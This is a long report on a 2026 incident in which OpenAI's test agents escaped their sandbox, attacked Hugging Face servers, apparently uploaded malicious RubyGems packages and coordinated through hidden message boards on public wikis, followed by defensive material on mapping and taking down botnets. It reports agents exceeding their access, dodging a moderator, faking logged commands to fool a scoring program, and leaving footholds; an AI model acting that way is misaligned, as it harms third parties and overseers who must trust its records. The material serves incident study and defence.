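Only that last exchange led OpenAI to connect the two investigations, 55 days after the first sighting. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert of 27 June was the best missed opportunity to intervene. The on-call staff correctly identified the test and the message board two weeks before the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI has not given a detailed reason for letting the test continue, but the alert probably looked less serious because network scans are expected in a hacking test. Model providers have the same difficulty judging the activity of penetration testers.

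The response to the crash in July dealt only with the server. Rebuilding it happened to erase the board, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new board on the new server. OpenAI had trained the model behind them while the first board existed. That training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so the model had learned a habit that rebuilding the server could not remove.

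OpenAI also had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote frankly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may be too favourable. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

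Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some refused to take part in the attack and left the board. According to OpenAI, others took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts its security alerts, and that several alerts together revealed the intruder, who had moved through the company's systems over a weekend. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours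 instead of days.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also installed a small control program that fetched new instructions every five seconds, as often as the implants at the dental clinic did. But the instructions came from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, so a search for regular contact with unfamiliar outside servers would probably have missed this command channel.

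In its first disclosure, Hugging Face correctly concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not identify the model they ran on. The company still could not tell how many agents there were. Its detailed timeline of 27 July described a single agent from a single test run, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, which adds that the message board became known only when the two companies presented at the conference in August. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agents did on its servers, but the evidence that hundreds of them were coordinating was on OpenAI's server.

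### 18,000 posts on a disused wiki

The wiki case began after the Hugging Face attack, when a group of independent researchers searched the internet for other traces of AI agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their account of the method. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might manage to write on even if its developer allowed it only to read. They then used a script to examine each kind. The list included old wikis, one of which was DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers.

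*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026), published on 4 September, reported about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers to timed research questions and ways around their restrictions. The wiki's regular users had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade, whereas agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The site worked rather like a network telescope, because almost any activity there was suspicious. The same posts would have been much harder to notice on a busy forum.

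The agents also made little effort to disguise themselves. They used about 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names were weak evidence on their own because anyone could have chosen them. Server logs also pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The attribution became firm when OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, which a spokesperson had at first declined to do, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026).

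A moderator of a German wiki noticed posts by AI agents on 2 June, within ten days of the first one, and began deleting them as spam. The moderator had no reason to suspect that they came from a leading AI company's agents. On 19 June an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Stanciuc's claim in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) that nobody noticed until late August is therefore wrong, or at least misleading.

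OpenAI staff apparently knew about the wiki in June too. The first visits from internet addresses linked to the company came on 21 June, and on 26 June there were visits from 33 such addresses. The agents stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI discovered the wiki and intervened. This explanation fits the dates well, but it is based only on addresses and timing. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August, does not mention the wiki.

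Reuters reported, in passages that Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before publication and kept it quiet. This is consistent with the June visits, because the staff who looked at the wiki may not have told senior officials immediately. Four people also told Reuters that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

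Von Arx and colleagues think the agents on the wiki were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) gives one reason in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*: the wiki agents had permission to read the web, while the others had to break out of an isolated test. If the groups were separate, two groups of OpenAI's agents independently set up message boards within about two weeks of each other in May.

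### RubyGems and more websites

On 11 May the security company Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages on RubyGems, a public library of software for the programming language Ruby (Mend, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*). Within a day Mend was dealing with tens of thousands, uploaded from thousands of accounts, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users. Defenders detected the attack almost immediately, but The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was behind it.

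Exactly four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed hundreds of the packages to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They also say the agents tried to steal users' access keys, but don't know whether this worked. Their only evidence was the published packages, and they qualify their claims with "we believe".

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) sets out the main evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and an AI model seemed to have written the code. The packages also collected the same sort of public documents as the wiki agents, using similar tricks. Willison finds this overlap the most convincing evidence, and the dates strengthen it. An impostor could easily have added "oai" to a name in May, but would also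 have had to imitate research tasks that outsiders did not describe until September. The attribution is still only probable, because another AI company's agents might have had similar tasks.

According to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that the tasks were benign. The tasks it assigned may have been benign, but the agents could still have tried to steal keys.

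The wiki posts also gave volunteers something specific to search for. Axios reports that within hours of publication, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had given the data to an AI agent and told it to find the same names and phrases elsewhere. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the findings of six individuals or groups. Some had looked for identical text, and others for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. One investigator counted 18 additional sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. All six agreed on more than ten, but Reuters could not verify each one.

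These attributions vary a lot in strength. A long identical string posted on two sites at about the same time is good evidence of a connection, but a similar username is not. At the time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The method can find only agents that reused their names, phrases or questions, so even a complete list of such sites would not cover all agent activity.

Few of the affected organisations seem to have learned of the activity from OpenAI. The company informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and had reported a flaw in the software server to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July. But Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI had not contacted him. According to Kitts and colleagues, it had not told RubyGems either. Willison points out that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or knew of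 it and said nothing. Either way, the people best placed to look for stolen keys or leftover accounts did not know which agents had been on their systems.

### Footholds left behind by accident

None of these groups was a latent network. The agents worked on tasks that OpenAI had given them, wrote to one another in readable English, and used most of their access right away. There is no known evidence that they collected footholds on large numbers of devices for later use. OpenAI could also switch them off. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI, because many test runs ended.

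The agents did leave footholds, however. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the company's systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had abandoned on the software server less than a week before, and used them to become administrators again. Nothing suggests that the earlier agents had planned this, and no one was directing both groups.

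The 50,000 routers would leave little of the evidence that exposed these agents. A crash revealed the unauthorised account at OpenAI, and the volume of posts made the wiki conspicuous. Routers that check in once a day would neither overload a server nor leave readable messages on a public website, and searching for text would not detect an implant that exchanges a few encrypted packets. The wiki researchers' approach is easier to reuse. They asked where agents with certain restrictions would be able to leave messages, and looked there before they had a sample of what they were looking for.

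### A warning or a security failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, sees the Hugging Face incident as a warning about what comes next. In a personal essay, Cotra compared it with the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents worked together on projects that continued after individual agents had stopped. Cotra thinks that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. The July agents hardly tried to hide from people, but in Cotra's view they easily could have. Amodei's forecast of a persistent botnet relies on a similar expectation that more capable agents will behave the same way.

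The strongest evidence for this concern is that the agents tampered with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program rather than human investigators. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors receive. The two findings may concern different logs, but an investigator should still prefer records the agents cannot reach, such as those of the surrounding network.

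Misra and Guerrero-Saade see a more ordinary failure. Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the incident negligence, and Misra told Ortutay that "no security engineer would ever let that system run". OpenAI's findings support Misra's criticism of both the security and the training. Many tests shared the same credentials for the software server, and training had rewarded some agents for probing the systems around them. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

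Negligence better explains why the activity lasted so long. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped, these agents would probably never have reached Hugging Face. But the staff had that chance only because an agent scanned the network conspicuously enough to trigger an alarm. Cotra is concerned about agents that avoid such mistakes, and better alarm-handling procedures would do little against agents that don't trigger alarms.

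Agents also behaved this way outside OpenAI's setup. The law firm Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, mostly running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public code repository into a shared message board. These tests make one company's mistakes a less complete explanation for the behavior, but they do not show that agents could stay hidden from people looking for them. An AI company could test this by telling agents in a sealed copy of its network to keep a message board secret and measuring how long its security staff took to find it.

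## Mapping a network and deciding when to act

One compromised router can lead defenders to others, much as the posts on the German wiki led researchers to more sites. But the operator may notice the search and either use the routers at once or move them out of the defenders' reach.

### From one router to the rest

Investigators usually start by copying the implant and taking it apart on an isolated computer. They look for the address of a command server, a list of other compromised routers, or code distinctive enough to search for. The operator can't see this work unless the copy reaches the internet and checks in from an unfamiliar place. Uploading the implant to a public malware-checking service is riskier, because operators can look there for their own code. Removing the router is fairly safe, because at the turnover assumed earlier, an operator with 50,000 routers loses about 27 a day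 anyway.

The investigators can then look for the same features elsewhere, as Mandiant's customers did in their backups and Censys did in its old scans. Searching existing records sends nothing to the compromised devices, but a new scan that tries to make implants respond sends traffic that the operator may log. Sharing the features with hundreds of companies makes a leak more likely.

If the implant contains the address of its command server, internet providers can log every connection to that server instead of a sample. If the routers check in daily with one server, the 40 providers could list nearly all 50,000 within a day without sending the operator anything.

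### Crawlers and sensors

A peer-to-peer network has no such server, so defenders have to get the list from its members. *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) compares two ways to do this. A crawler requests a list of peers from one compromised device, then from each peer on that list, and so on. A sensor joins the network by posing as another compromised device and records which devices contact it.

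In the running example, each router lists 20 others at random, so a crawler would learn of 20 routers in the first round, about 400 in the second, and nearly all 50,000 by the fifth. Crawlers find a smaller share of real botnets. In November 2012, Rossow and colleagues spent 24 hours measuring one version of Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet of Windows computers. The crawler found 22,351 internet addresses and the sensor found 912,090. Sality's bots shared only one peer per request, and their lists left out computers that couldn't accept outside connections, including most computers behind a home router. For ZeroAccess, a botnet that didn't filter its lists, the sensor found only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many addresses as the crawler.

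A crawler should do better with routers, since many of them are directly reachable. A sensor takes longer to set up. Rossow and colleagues introduced theirs three weeks before measuring, so that it would be in enough bots' peer lists.

Crawlers and sensors can both give investigators away. *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets* (Andriesse, Rossow and Bos, 2015) reports finding 32 crawlers and ten sensors in two botnets, Sality and Zeus, the second of which stole banking passwords. Security companies, national response teams and researchers ran these tools, and all of them had flaws that made them easy to tell from real bots. Even a crawler that imitates a bot's messages perfectly stands out, because it contacts far more devices than a bot would. The operators of Zeus blocked some of these tools and flooded defenders' servers with traffic after attempts to take over the botnet.

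Crawling slowly is less conspicuous. At one request per second, a crawler would need 14 hours to contact 50,000 routers. At one per minute it would need five weeks, and by then part of the map would be out of date. An AI agent running the network could also check for unusual visitors all day, which few human operators would have the patience to do.

### Ten days inside Torpig

A sinkhole makes compromised devices report to the defenders. The best-measured example is the 2009 takeover of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details and passwords from Windows computers. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) explains that Torpig's bots calculated their command server's domain name from the date, so it changed every week. The team, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out the formula and found that the operators had not registered the names for the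 coming weeks. The team registered three weeks' worth, when a name cost $5 to $10 a year, and set up a server that gave the replies the bots expected.

This was possible because Torpig used few domain names. A newer version of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 a day, and registering them all would have cost at least $91 million a year.

The bots began using the new names on 25 January. Over the next ten days, the sinkhole recorded almost seven times as many internet addresses as machines.

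| | Internet addresses | Identified machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.8 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |

Stone-Gross and colleagues could count machines because each bot sent an identifier, normally derived from its hard disk. Some machines shared an identifier, so the team also compared details such as the version of Windows. The team then subtracted 114 machines that seemed to belong to other researchers or curious visitors.

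As with Mirai, IP addresses outnumbered infected machines because internet providers keep changing the addresses they assign. One computer used 694 addresses in ten days. Providers change addresses much more often in some countries than in others, so a count of addresses would have put Italy and Germany ahead of the United States, which had the most infected machines.

Shared addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount, because computers in an office that use one internet connection appear under the same address. The team found 9,336 infected machines behind 2,753 addresses. A count of addresses can therefore overstate the size of a whole botnet but understate the number of infected machines at a particular company.

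Over an hour, the two counts differed by only 1.3% on average. Torpig's bots checked in every 20 minutes, so an hour was long enough for every active machine to appear and too short for many to change address. About 49,000 machines were active at a time. For routers that check in daily, the equivalent period is a day. Over ten days, the same 50,000 routers could appear under as many as 500,000 addresses.

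Totals also depend on whether they include machines that left the botnet long ago. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) puts Sality's victims at more than 11 million devices over its lifetime. *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, which helped disrupt Sality this August, puts the number of infected machines at the end at just over 15,000.

A sinkhole can map a network quickly. More than three-quarters of the Torpig machines appeared within 48 hours, and many of the later ones were probably new infections. Sinkholing is also the step an operator is most likely to notice, because the devices stop reporting to the operator's server. On 4 February, Torpig's operators used Mebroot, a separate program on the same computers, to install a version with a new formula, and the team lost control. The team did not know why the operators hadn't done this sooner.

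The takeover did the botnet little lasting damage. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues report in *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (2011) that about 50,000 machines were still online at once in November 2009, a similar number to before the takeover. Several months after the takeover, the operators had also introduced stronger encryption, which made their server harder to imitate. That may have been a response to the research or a routine update.

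### Other researchers in Storm

Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet that sent spam, attracted so many investigators that they distorted one another's measurements. In *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues found that on a typical day in 2008, simply counting identifiers would have suggested more than 900,000 bots, and counting addresses more than 300,000, when the true number was probably below 40,000.

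The team could detect the extra identifiers because Storm's programmers had mistakenly built a random-number generator that could produce only 32,767 identifiers, so a device with any other identifier was not a real bot. The visitors included at least seven other parties in five countries, one of which was flooding the network with thousands of fake addresses. On 10 March, about 5,000 supposed bots with forged addresses appeared at once and never answered a query.

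The team's own crawler added to the confusion by choosing a new random identifier for every message. Over time, anyone counting identifiers would have counted it as millions of bots.

The crawler also missed real bots at first. When Kanich and colleagues improved how it reached computers behind home routers, the number of active Storm bots it found rose from 22,833 the day before the change to 37,472 the day after. A team that didn't know about the change might have mistaken this 64% increase for growth in the network.

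Defenders of the 50,000 routers would face the same problem if several companies investigated at once. They could reduce it by sharing the addresses of their crawlers and sensors, but any shared list could leak. Directly checking a sample of the supposed routers would be safer and would also catch false addresses that the operator had planted.

### Another month of watching

Suppose defenders have mapped 30,000 compromised routers. They can estimate the total by checking the map against routers found by a separate method. If technicians find 100 this way and 60 are already on the map, the map covers about 60% of the network, which puts the total at about 50,000. The true total is probably between 43,000 and 60,000, or higher if both methods tend to find the same easy cases. If the total is 50,000 and the defenders act now, the operator keeps 20,000 routers. If they wait four weeks and add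 1,000 routers a week, the map would cover 34,000 and the operator would keep 16,000.

Waiting could also go wrong. Let p be the chance that, during those four weeks, the operator either activates the network or discovers the investigation. Assume that in both cases the defenders are too late and all 50,000 routers remain available to the operator. Assume also that the network isn't growing, that the defenders can remove every router on the map, and that each router is equally useful. Waiting and acting now then leave the operator with the same number of routers on average when

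(1 − p) × 16,000 + p × 50,000 = 20,000

which gives p = 4,000/34,000, or about 12%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the combined chance of activation and discovery is lower than that, or about 3% a week. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Situation | Chance that cancels the gain from four more weeks |
|---|---|
| 30,000 routers mapped, as above | 12% |
| Only 5,000 mapped so far | 44% |
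| A team is ready to cut off half of the 30,000 as soon as the operator reacts | 21% |
| The network grows by 500 routers a week until defenders act and close the way in | 6% |
| It grows by 1,000 a week until then | 0% |

Waiting makes most sense early, when defenders have little to lose, and less sense as they map more of the network. It is also safer if they prepare the cut-off in advance. The agent at the dental clinic had a new command server running within six minutes, so a team that needs a week to organise after the operator reacts will probably be too late.

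Nobody has a good estimate of p, the chance that operators notice they are being watched. Torpig's operators ended researchers' takeover of the botnet after ten days, but a sinkhole is far easier to notice than a provider logging connections. Defenders who use only existing records could reasonably watch for longer than those who run a crawler.

Counting routers also overstates what the extra month achieves against an operator that adapts. After losing most of the network, agents could attack at once with the routers they still had. They could also give those routers new implants and a new command channel, which would make much of the defenders' knowledge useless, and break into more routers to replace the ones they lost. At 1,000 new routers a day, an operator left with 20,000 would be back to 50,000 in 30 days, while one left with 16,000 would need 34, so the extra month of mapping would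 delay the recovery by four days.

The month would be worth much more if the planned attack needed, say, 18,000 routers, because 20,000 would be enough and 16,000 would not. If the attack needed only 10,000, neither option would prevent it.

Defenders therefore have better reasons to wait than finding more compromised routers. They may not yet know how the agents get in, in which case the agents can return. They also may not know whether the routers have a second command channel. Torpig's operators regained control through Mebroot, and Rossow and colleagues found that several peer-to-peer botnets could use backup channels to recover from initially successful attacks. There is even less reason to wait for a complete map if all the routers depend on one central server, because redirecting its traffic to a sinkhole also cuts off unmapped routers and lets defenders list them.

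Long preparation gives a botnet time to do harm, as Sality shows. According to Kapko, Europol dates the work behind the August operation to 2017. CyberInsider reports that researchers linked the botnet to attacks on a Ukrainian web forum in February 2022 and a Russian cryptocurrency exchange in 2023. Much of the delay was probably unavoidable. The Record reports that Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike told Reuters the disruption needed extensive reverse-engineering and was the company's most complex botnet takeover. But Sality's operator was mainly after money and rarely used the botnet for attacks like these. Nine years of preparation would be much harder to justify for a latent network whose purpose nobody knows.

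### When to warn the owners

Once defenders have mapped a network, they know of thousands of victims who are unaware that their devices are compromised. This problem was acute for the Torpig team, because the bots sent it the passwords they stole, including those for 8,310 accounts at 410 banks and other financial institutions. The team had decided in advance to minimise harm to the victims and to collect enough information to notify them. It worked with internet providers and US authorities to notify victims, but the number of institutions made this "a monumental effort".

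The argument for early notice is that owners bear the risk of waiting without having agreed to it. A hospital that knows one of its devices is compromised can disconnect the device, change its passwords and check whether the intruder has gone further. RubyGems and the wiki host apparently heard nothing from OpenAI, so they had no such chance. Notice can also slow a network's spread. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Kimwolf, one of the botnets that US authorities acted against in March, spread somewhat less after January, when the security company Synthient published the flaw it was using.

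The argument for secrecy is that warning one owner can put all the others at risk. If the operator finds out and moves the network, the defenders may no longer be able to help the others. The operator may even own one of the devices on the map.

The risk of a leak depends on how many owners the defenders warn. Suppose each warning has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the operator. Warning 20 hospitals then carries a 2% risk, while warning all 30,000 mapped owners makes a leak practically certain. Defenders who have decided to wait four weeks could warn about 125 owners before the risk from leaks alone reached the 12% from the earlier calculation. If those owners cleaned their routers, the operator would probably not notice, because ordinary turnover removes about 800 routers a month.

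Defenders can therefore warn some owners before others. They should immediately tell hospitals, utilities and others for whom a foothold could be dangerous, by phone if possible, and ask them to keep the warning confidential. Most households can reasonably wait a few weeks, provided defenders set the date in advance so that they don't keep postponing the warning to map more routers. Secrecy may not last until then anyway. While GreyNoise was still holding back its findings on the ASUS routers, Sekoia published related ones.

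After the cut-off, the operator knows that defenders have acted, so there is little reason left for secrecy. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected devices, is now helping internet providers find Sality's victims. When CrowdStrike disrupted Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, it published the address of its sinkhole so that any organisation could search its own records for infected machines (CrowdStrike, *Disrupting Glassworm*).

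If an internet provider changes its customers' addresses daily, it needs to know both a compromised router's address and when the router checked in, or it may warn the wrong household. Addresses that only a crawler has reported need to be checked before a warning is sent. In the botnets that Rossow and colleagues studied, crawlers could not verify 60% to 87% of the devices they listed.

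## Taking a network down

A takedown ends an operator's control of a botnet, but it doesn't necessarily clean the devices. Police and companies might cut 50,000 routers off from their operator within a day and still leave an implant on each one and the flaw that let the intruder in. Removing the implants and fixing the flaws takes longer, and much of that work falls to people who had no part in the investigation, such as manufacturers and the routers' owners.

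| Step | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Get legal authority | Prosecutors and courts in each country concerned | Weeks or months before |
| Seize or block servers and domains | Police, hosting companies, domain registries | At the agreed hour |
| Break peer-to-peer links | Security companies, with help from internet providers | At the agreed hour |
| Suspend the operator's accounts, including any with an AI company | Cloud, AI and payment companies | At the agreed hour |
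| Close the original weakness | Manufacturers, internet providers, owners | Before removal or together with it |
| Remove the implants | Owners, internet providers, or police with a court order | From the same day to years later |
| Check for a return | Sinkhole operators, internet providers | As long as infected devices remain |

Acting at the agreed hour matters because many botnets have a spare command channel. If police seize the main server on Monday and the registries (the organisations that run domain endings such as .com) redirect the backup domains on Thursday, the operator has three days to send every router a new implant. Glassworm, the botnet aimed at software developers, had four channels. According to CrowdStrike, one of them stored server addresses in the Solana blockchain, where no court can have them deleted. CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation disrupted all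 four at once on 26 May 2026.

Removing the implant and closing the weakness also belong together, because otherwise an intruder can break into the same router again.

### Conficker's 50,000 names a day

Conficker, the Windows worm of 2008, is the closest precedent for a huge botnet that its operator hardly used. Like Torpig's bots, the infected computers looked for instructions at domain names calculated from the date. The first two versions produced 250 names a day, few enough for defenders to register in advance.

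A similar defence had just failed against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. The security company FireEye registered Srizbi's future domain names for about two weeks, then ran out of money, and the botnet's operators regained control. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 of the group's members, explains how a larger alliance avoided the same failure. Microsoft, registries, security companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group and persuaded ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, to waive its fees. By 12 February 2009, when the group announced itself, it held every domain name that Conficker could use over the next ten days.

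The author responded within weeks with a version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to reach the registries that managed those endings, and the vast majority cooperated. On 1 April, the first day of the longer lists, the group blocked every name. The formula sometimes produced names that already had owners, including one that belonged to Southwest Airlines, so volunteers also had to research these cases. They shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake and restored them.

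This defence had to be almost perfect every day. A computer with an early version tried all 250 names, so one missed name could let the author reach the whole botnet. With the later version, each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one missed name would let the author reach about 1% of the computers in a day. But if the group blocked 99.9% of the names and the author registered the remaining 50, each computer would have a 39% chance of trying at least one of them in a day and a 97% chance in a week.

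In March the group mistakenly failed to register two or three names, and the author used the gaps to move more computers to the new version. Nearly a million computers switched in all.

Members nevertheless regard keeping the author from controlling the botnet as their biggest success. That claim is more plausible for the millions of computers that still ran the earlier versions than for the upgraded ones, which also had a peer-to-peer channel. A week after the group's complete success on 1 April, the author used that channel to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Even for the earlier versions, the lack of an attack is weak evidence that blocking prevented one, since, as the Rendon Group notes, the author didn't seem to be trying very hard.

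Members were much harsher about the effort to clean infected computers, which some called an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and 13 million computers still had the early versions, although Microsoft had issued the necessary update before the first infection. The group started serious clean-up work late, contacted internet providers haphazardly, and had no plan for ending the effort. Volunteers burned out, and some country registries eventually refused to keep blocking names. Asked what they would tell themselves a year earlier, members most often said to prepare for a longer fight. One technical task would have taken six months, and nobody began it because they didn't expect the group to last that long.

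Blocking domains is therefore a temporary measure. Defenders have to keep it up every day until somebody cleans the devices, while the operator can wait for them to make one mistake.

### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had three ways to reach its operators. Infected computers passed updates to one another over a peer-to-peer channel. They also sent stolen data through selected infected machines that relayed it towards the operators' servers. If the peer-to-peer channel failed, each computer generated 1,000 domain names a week and checked those domains for instructions.

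Each earlier attack on the botnet left at least one of these routes open. Krebs on Security (2014) reports that Microsoft's seizure of Zeus domains in March 2012 had no effect on the peer-to-peer version. One of the people behind the eventual takeover told the site that the first attempt to break the peer-to-peer links failed because the defenders didn't know about the proxies. The operators also studied each attack and strengthened the botnet afterwards.

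The operation that worked, called Tovar, dealt with all three routes together. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) explains that the defenders joined the network as peers and replaced the entries in other computers' peer lists with the addresses of sinkholes. This stopped updates from spreading, but the computers could still communicate through the proxies. They would switch to a new proxy only if the current one became unreachable, so the defenders needed internet providers to help force them onto proxies the defenders controlled. The defenders also calculated the backup domain names in advance and pointed them at a server that gave a peer list of the defenders' choosing to any computer that tried those domains as a last resort.

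Several of these steps needed a court order. A US order authorised the substitute server. It also required registries to redirect the backup domains and internet providers to block the backup names ending in .ru. Some registries had volunteered, while others wanted an order first. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the FBI could also record the addresses of infected computers and pass them on for clean-up. Police from more than ten countries took part.

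The FBI began investigating in June 2012, decided late that year to target the botnet itself, and launched the operation on 30 May 2014. Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet Designed to Be ‘Impossible’* reports that the botnet's leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, noticed within an hour and fought for control for four or five hours. Just after the takeover, however, one expert told Krebs on Security that the operators hadn't fought back. Motherboard's later account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and comes from Elliott Peterson, the FBI agent who led the investigation.

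By July, all or nearly all the active computers were out of the operators' control, but the number of infections had fallen by only 31%, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. Peterson estimated that the botnet had about 300,000 computers when the FBI took it over and, more than a year later, about 30,000. Bogachev was still free. Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher who worked on the operation, said in eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* that nothing prevented the operators from building a new botnet.

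In the running example, defenders attacking the peer lists would have to isolate nearly every router to break up the network. Each of the 50,000 routers lists 20 others at random and appears on about 20 other lists, so it has about 40 links. If defenders isolate 90% of the routers, each of the 5,000 they missed still has about four links to others they missed, and an order could reach nearly all of them. The network breaks into small fragments only when the average falls below one link, which requires isolating more than 97.5% of the routers. Even then, an operator with a separate list of addresses might contact the fragments directly.

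### Deleting implants from a distance

A sinkhole leaves the malware in place. In December 2023 the FBI went further and deleted it from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon, the group that broke into US infrastructure, was using to disguise its location. The operation also blocked the routers from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* (January 2024).

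The block lasted only until the router restarted. Most of these old routers no longer received security updates, so nobody could fix the original weakness, and the FBI urged owners to replace them. If 3% of the routers restarted each week (an invented rate), half would lose their protection within 23 weeks. Volt Typhoon didn't need to recapture them, because it built the Silent Train network from other devices.

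The FBI used a different method in 2023 against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers. It redirected the botnet's traffic to FBI servers, which instructed the computers to download a program that removed Qakbot, KEYT reports. This is faster than waiting for owners to remove the malware, but it works only if defenders can send commands that the malware will accept. GameOver's operators controlled their network with a private cryptographic key, which may be one reason defenders isolated those computers without sending them a command to remove the malware. The Qakbot takedown did not stop the botnet's alleged leader from distributing malware by other means, according to the Justice Department.

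Operators may notice a remote clean-up and resist it. Chinese state-sponsored hackers tried and failed to stop the FBI from cleaning up a network of more than 200,000 devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

### Three operations in 2026

The action of 19 March 2026 against Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, four botnets with more than three million devices between them, focused on the operators' infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the investigative service of the US Defense Department's inspector general seized virtual servers and domains registered in the United States. *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Canadian and German authorities targeted the operators and that several technology companies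 helped. Seizing a few servers can stop operators from controlling millions of devices, but it doesn't fix the devices' flaws, so any camera or router left unrepaired can be compromised again.

A platform company can do much to take a network down, as Google did in the July operation against NetNut. NetNut sold access to other people's internet connections through more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android televisions and streaming boxes. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, reports that the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of domains while Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control its software. Google also disabled apps that contained the software and set Android's built-in protection to warn users.

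Google estimates that its actions reduced the pool of devices by millions. Few police forces could reach that many on their own. NetNut also had a public business, with customers and resellers, which gave investigators more to seize than a latent network would. Even so, its main sales website stayed online at first, possibly because another country's rules applied to the domain.

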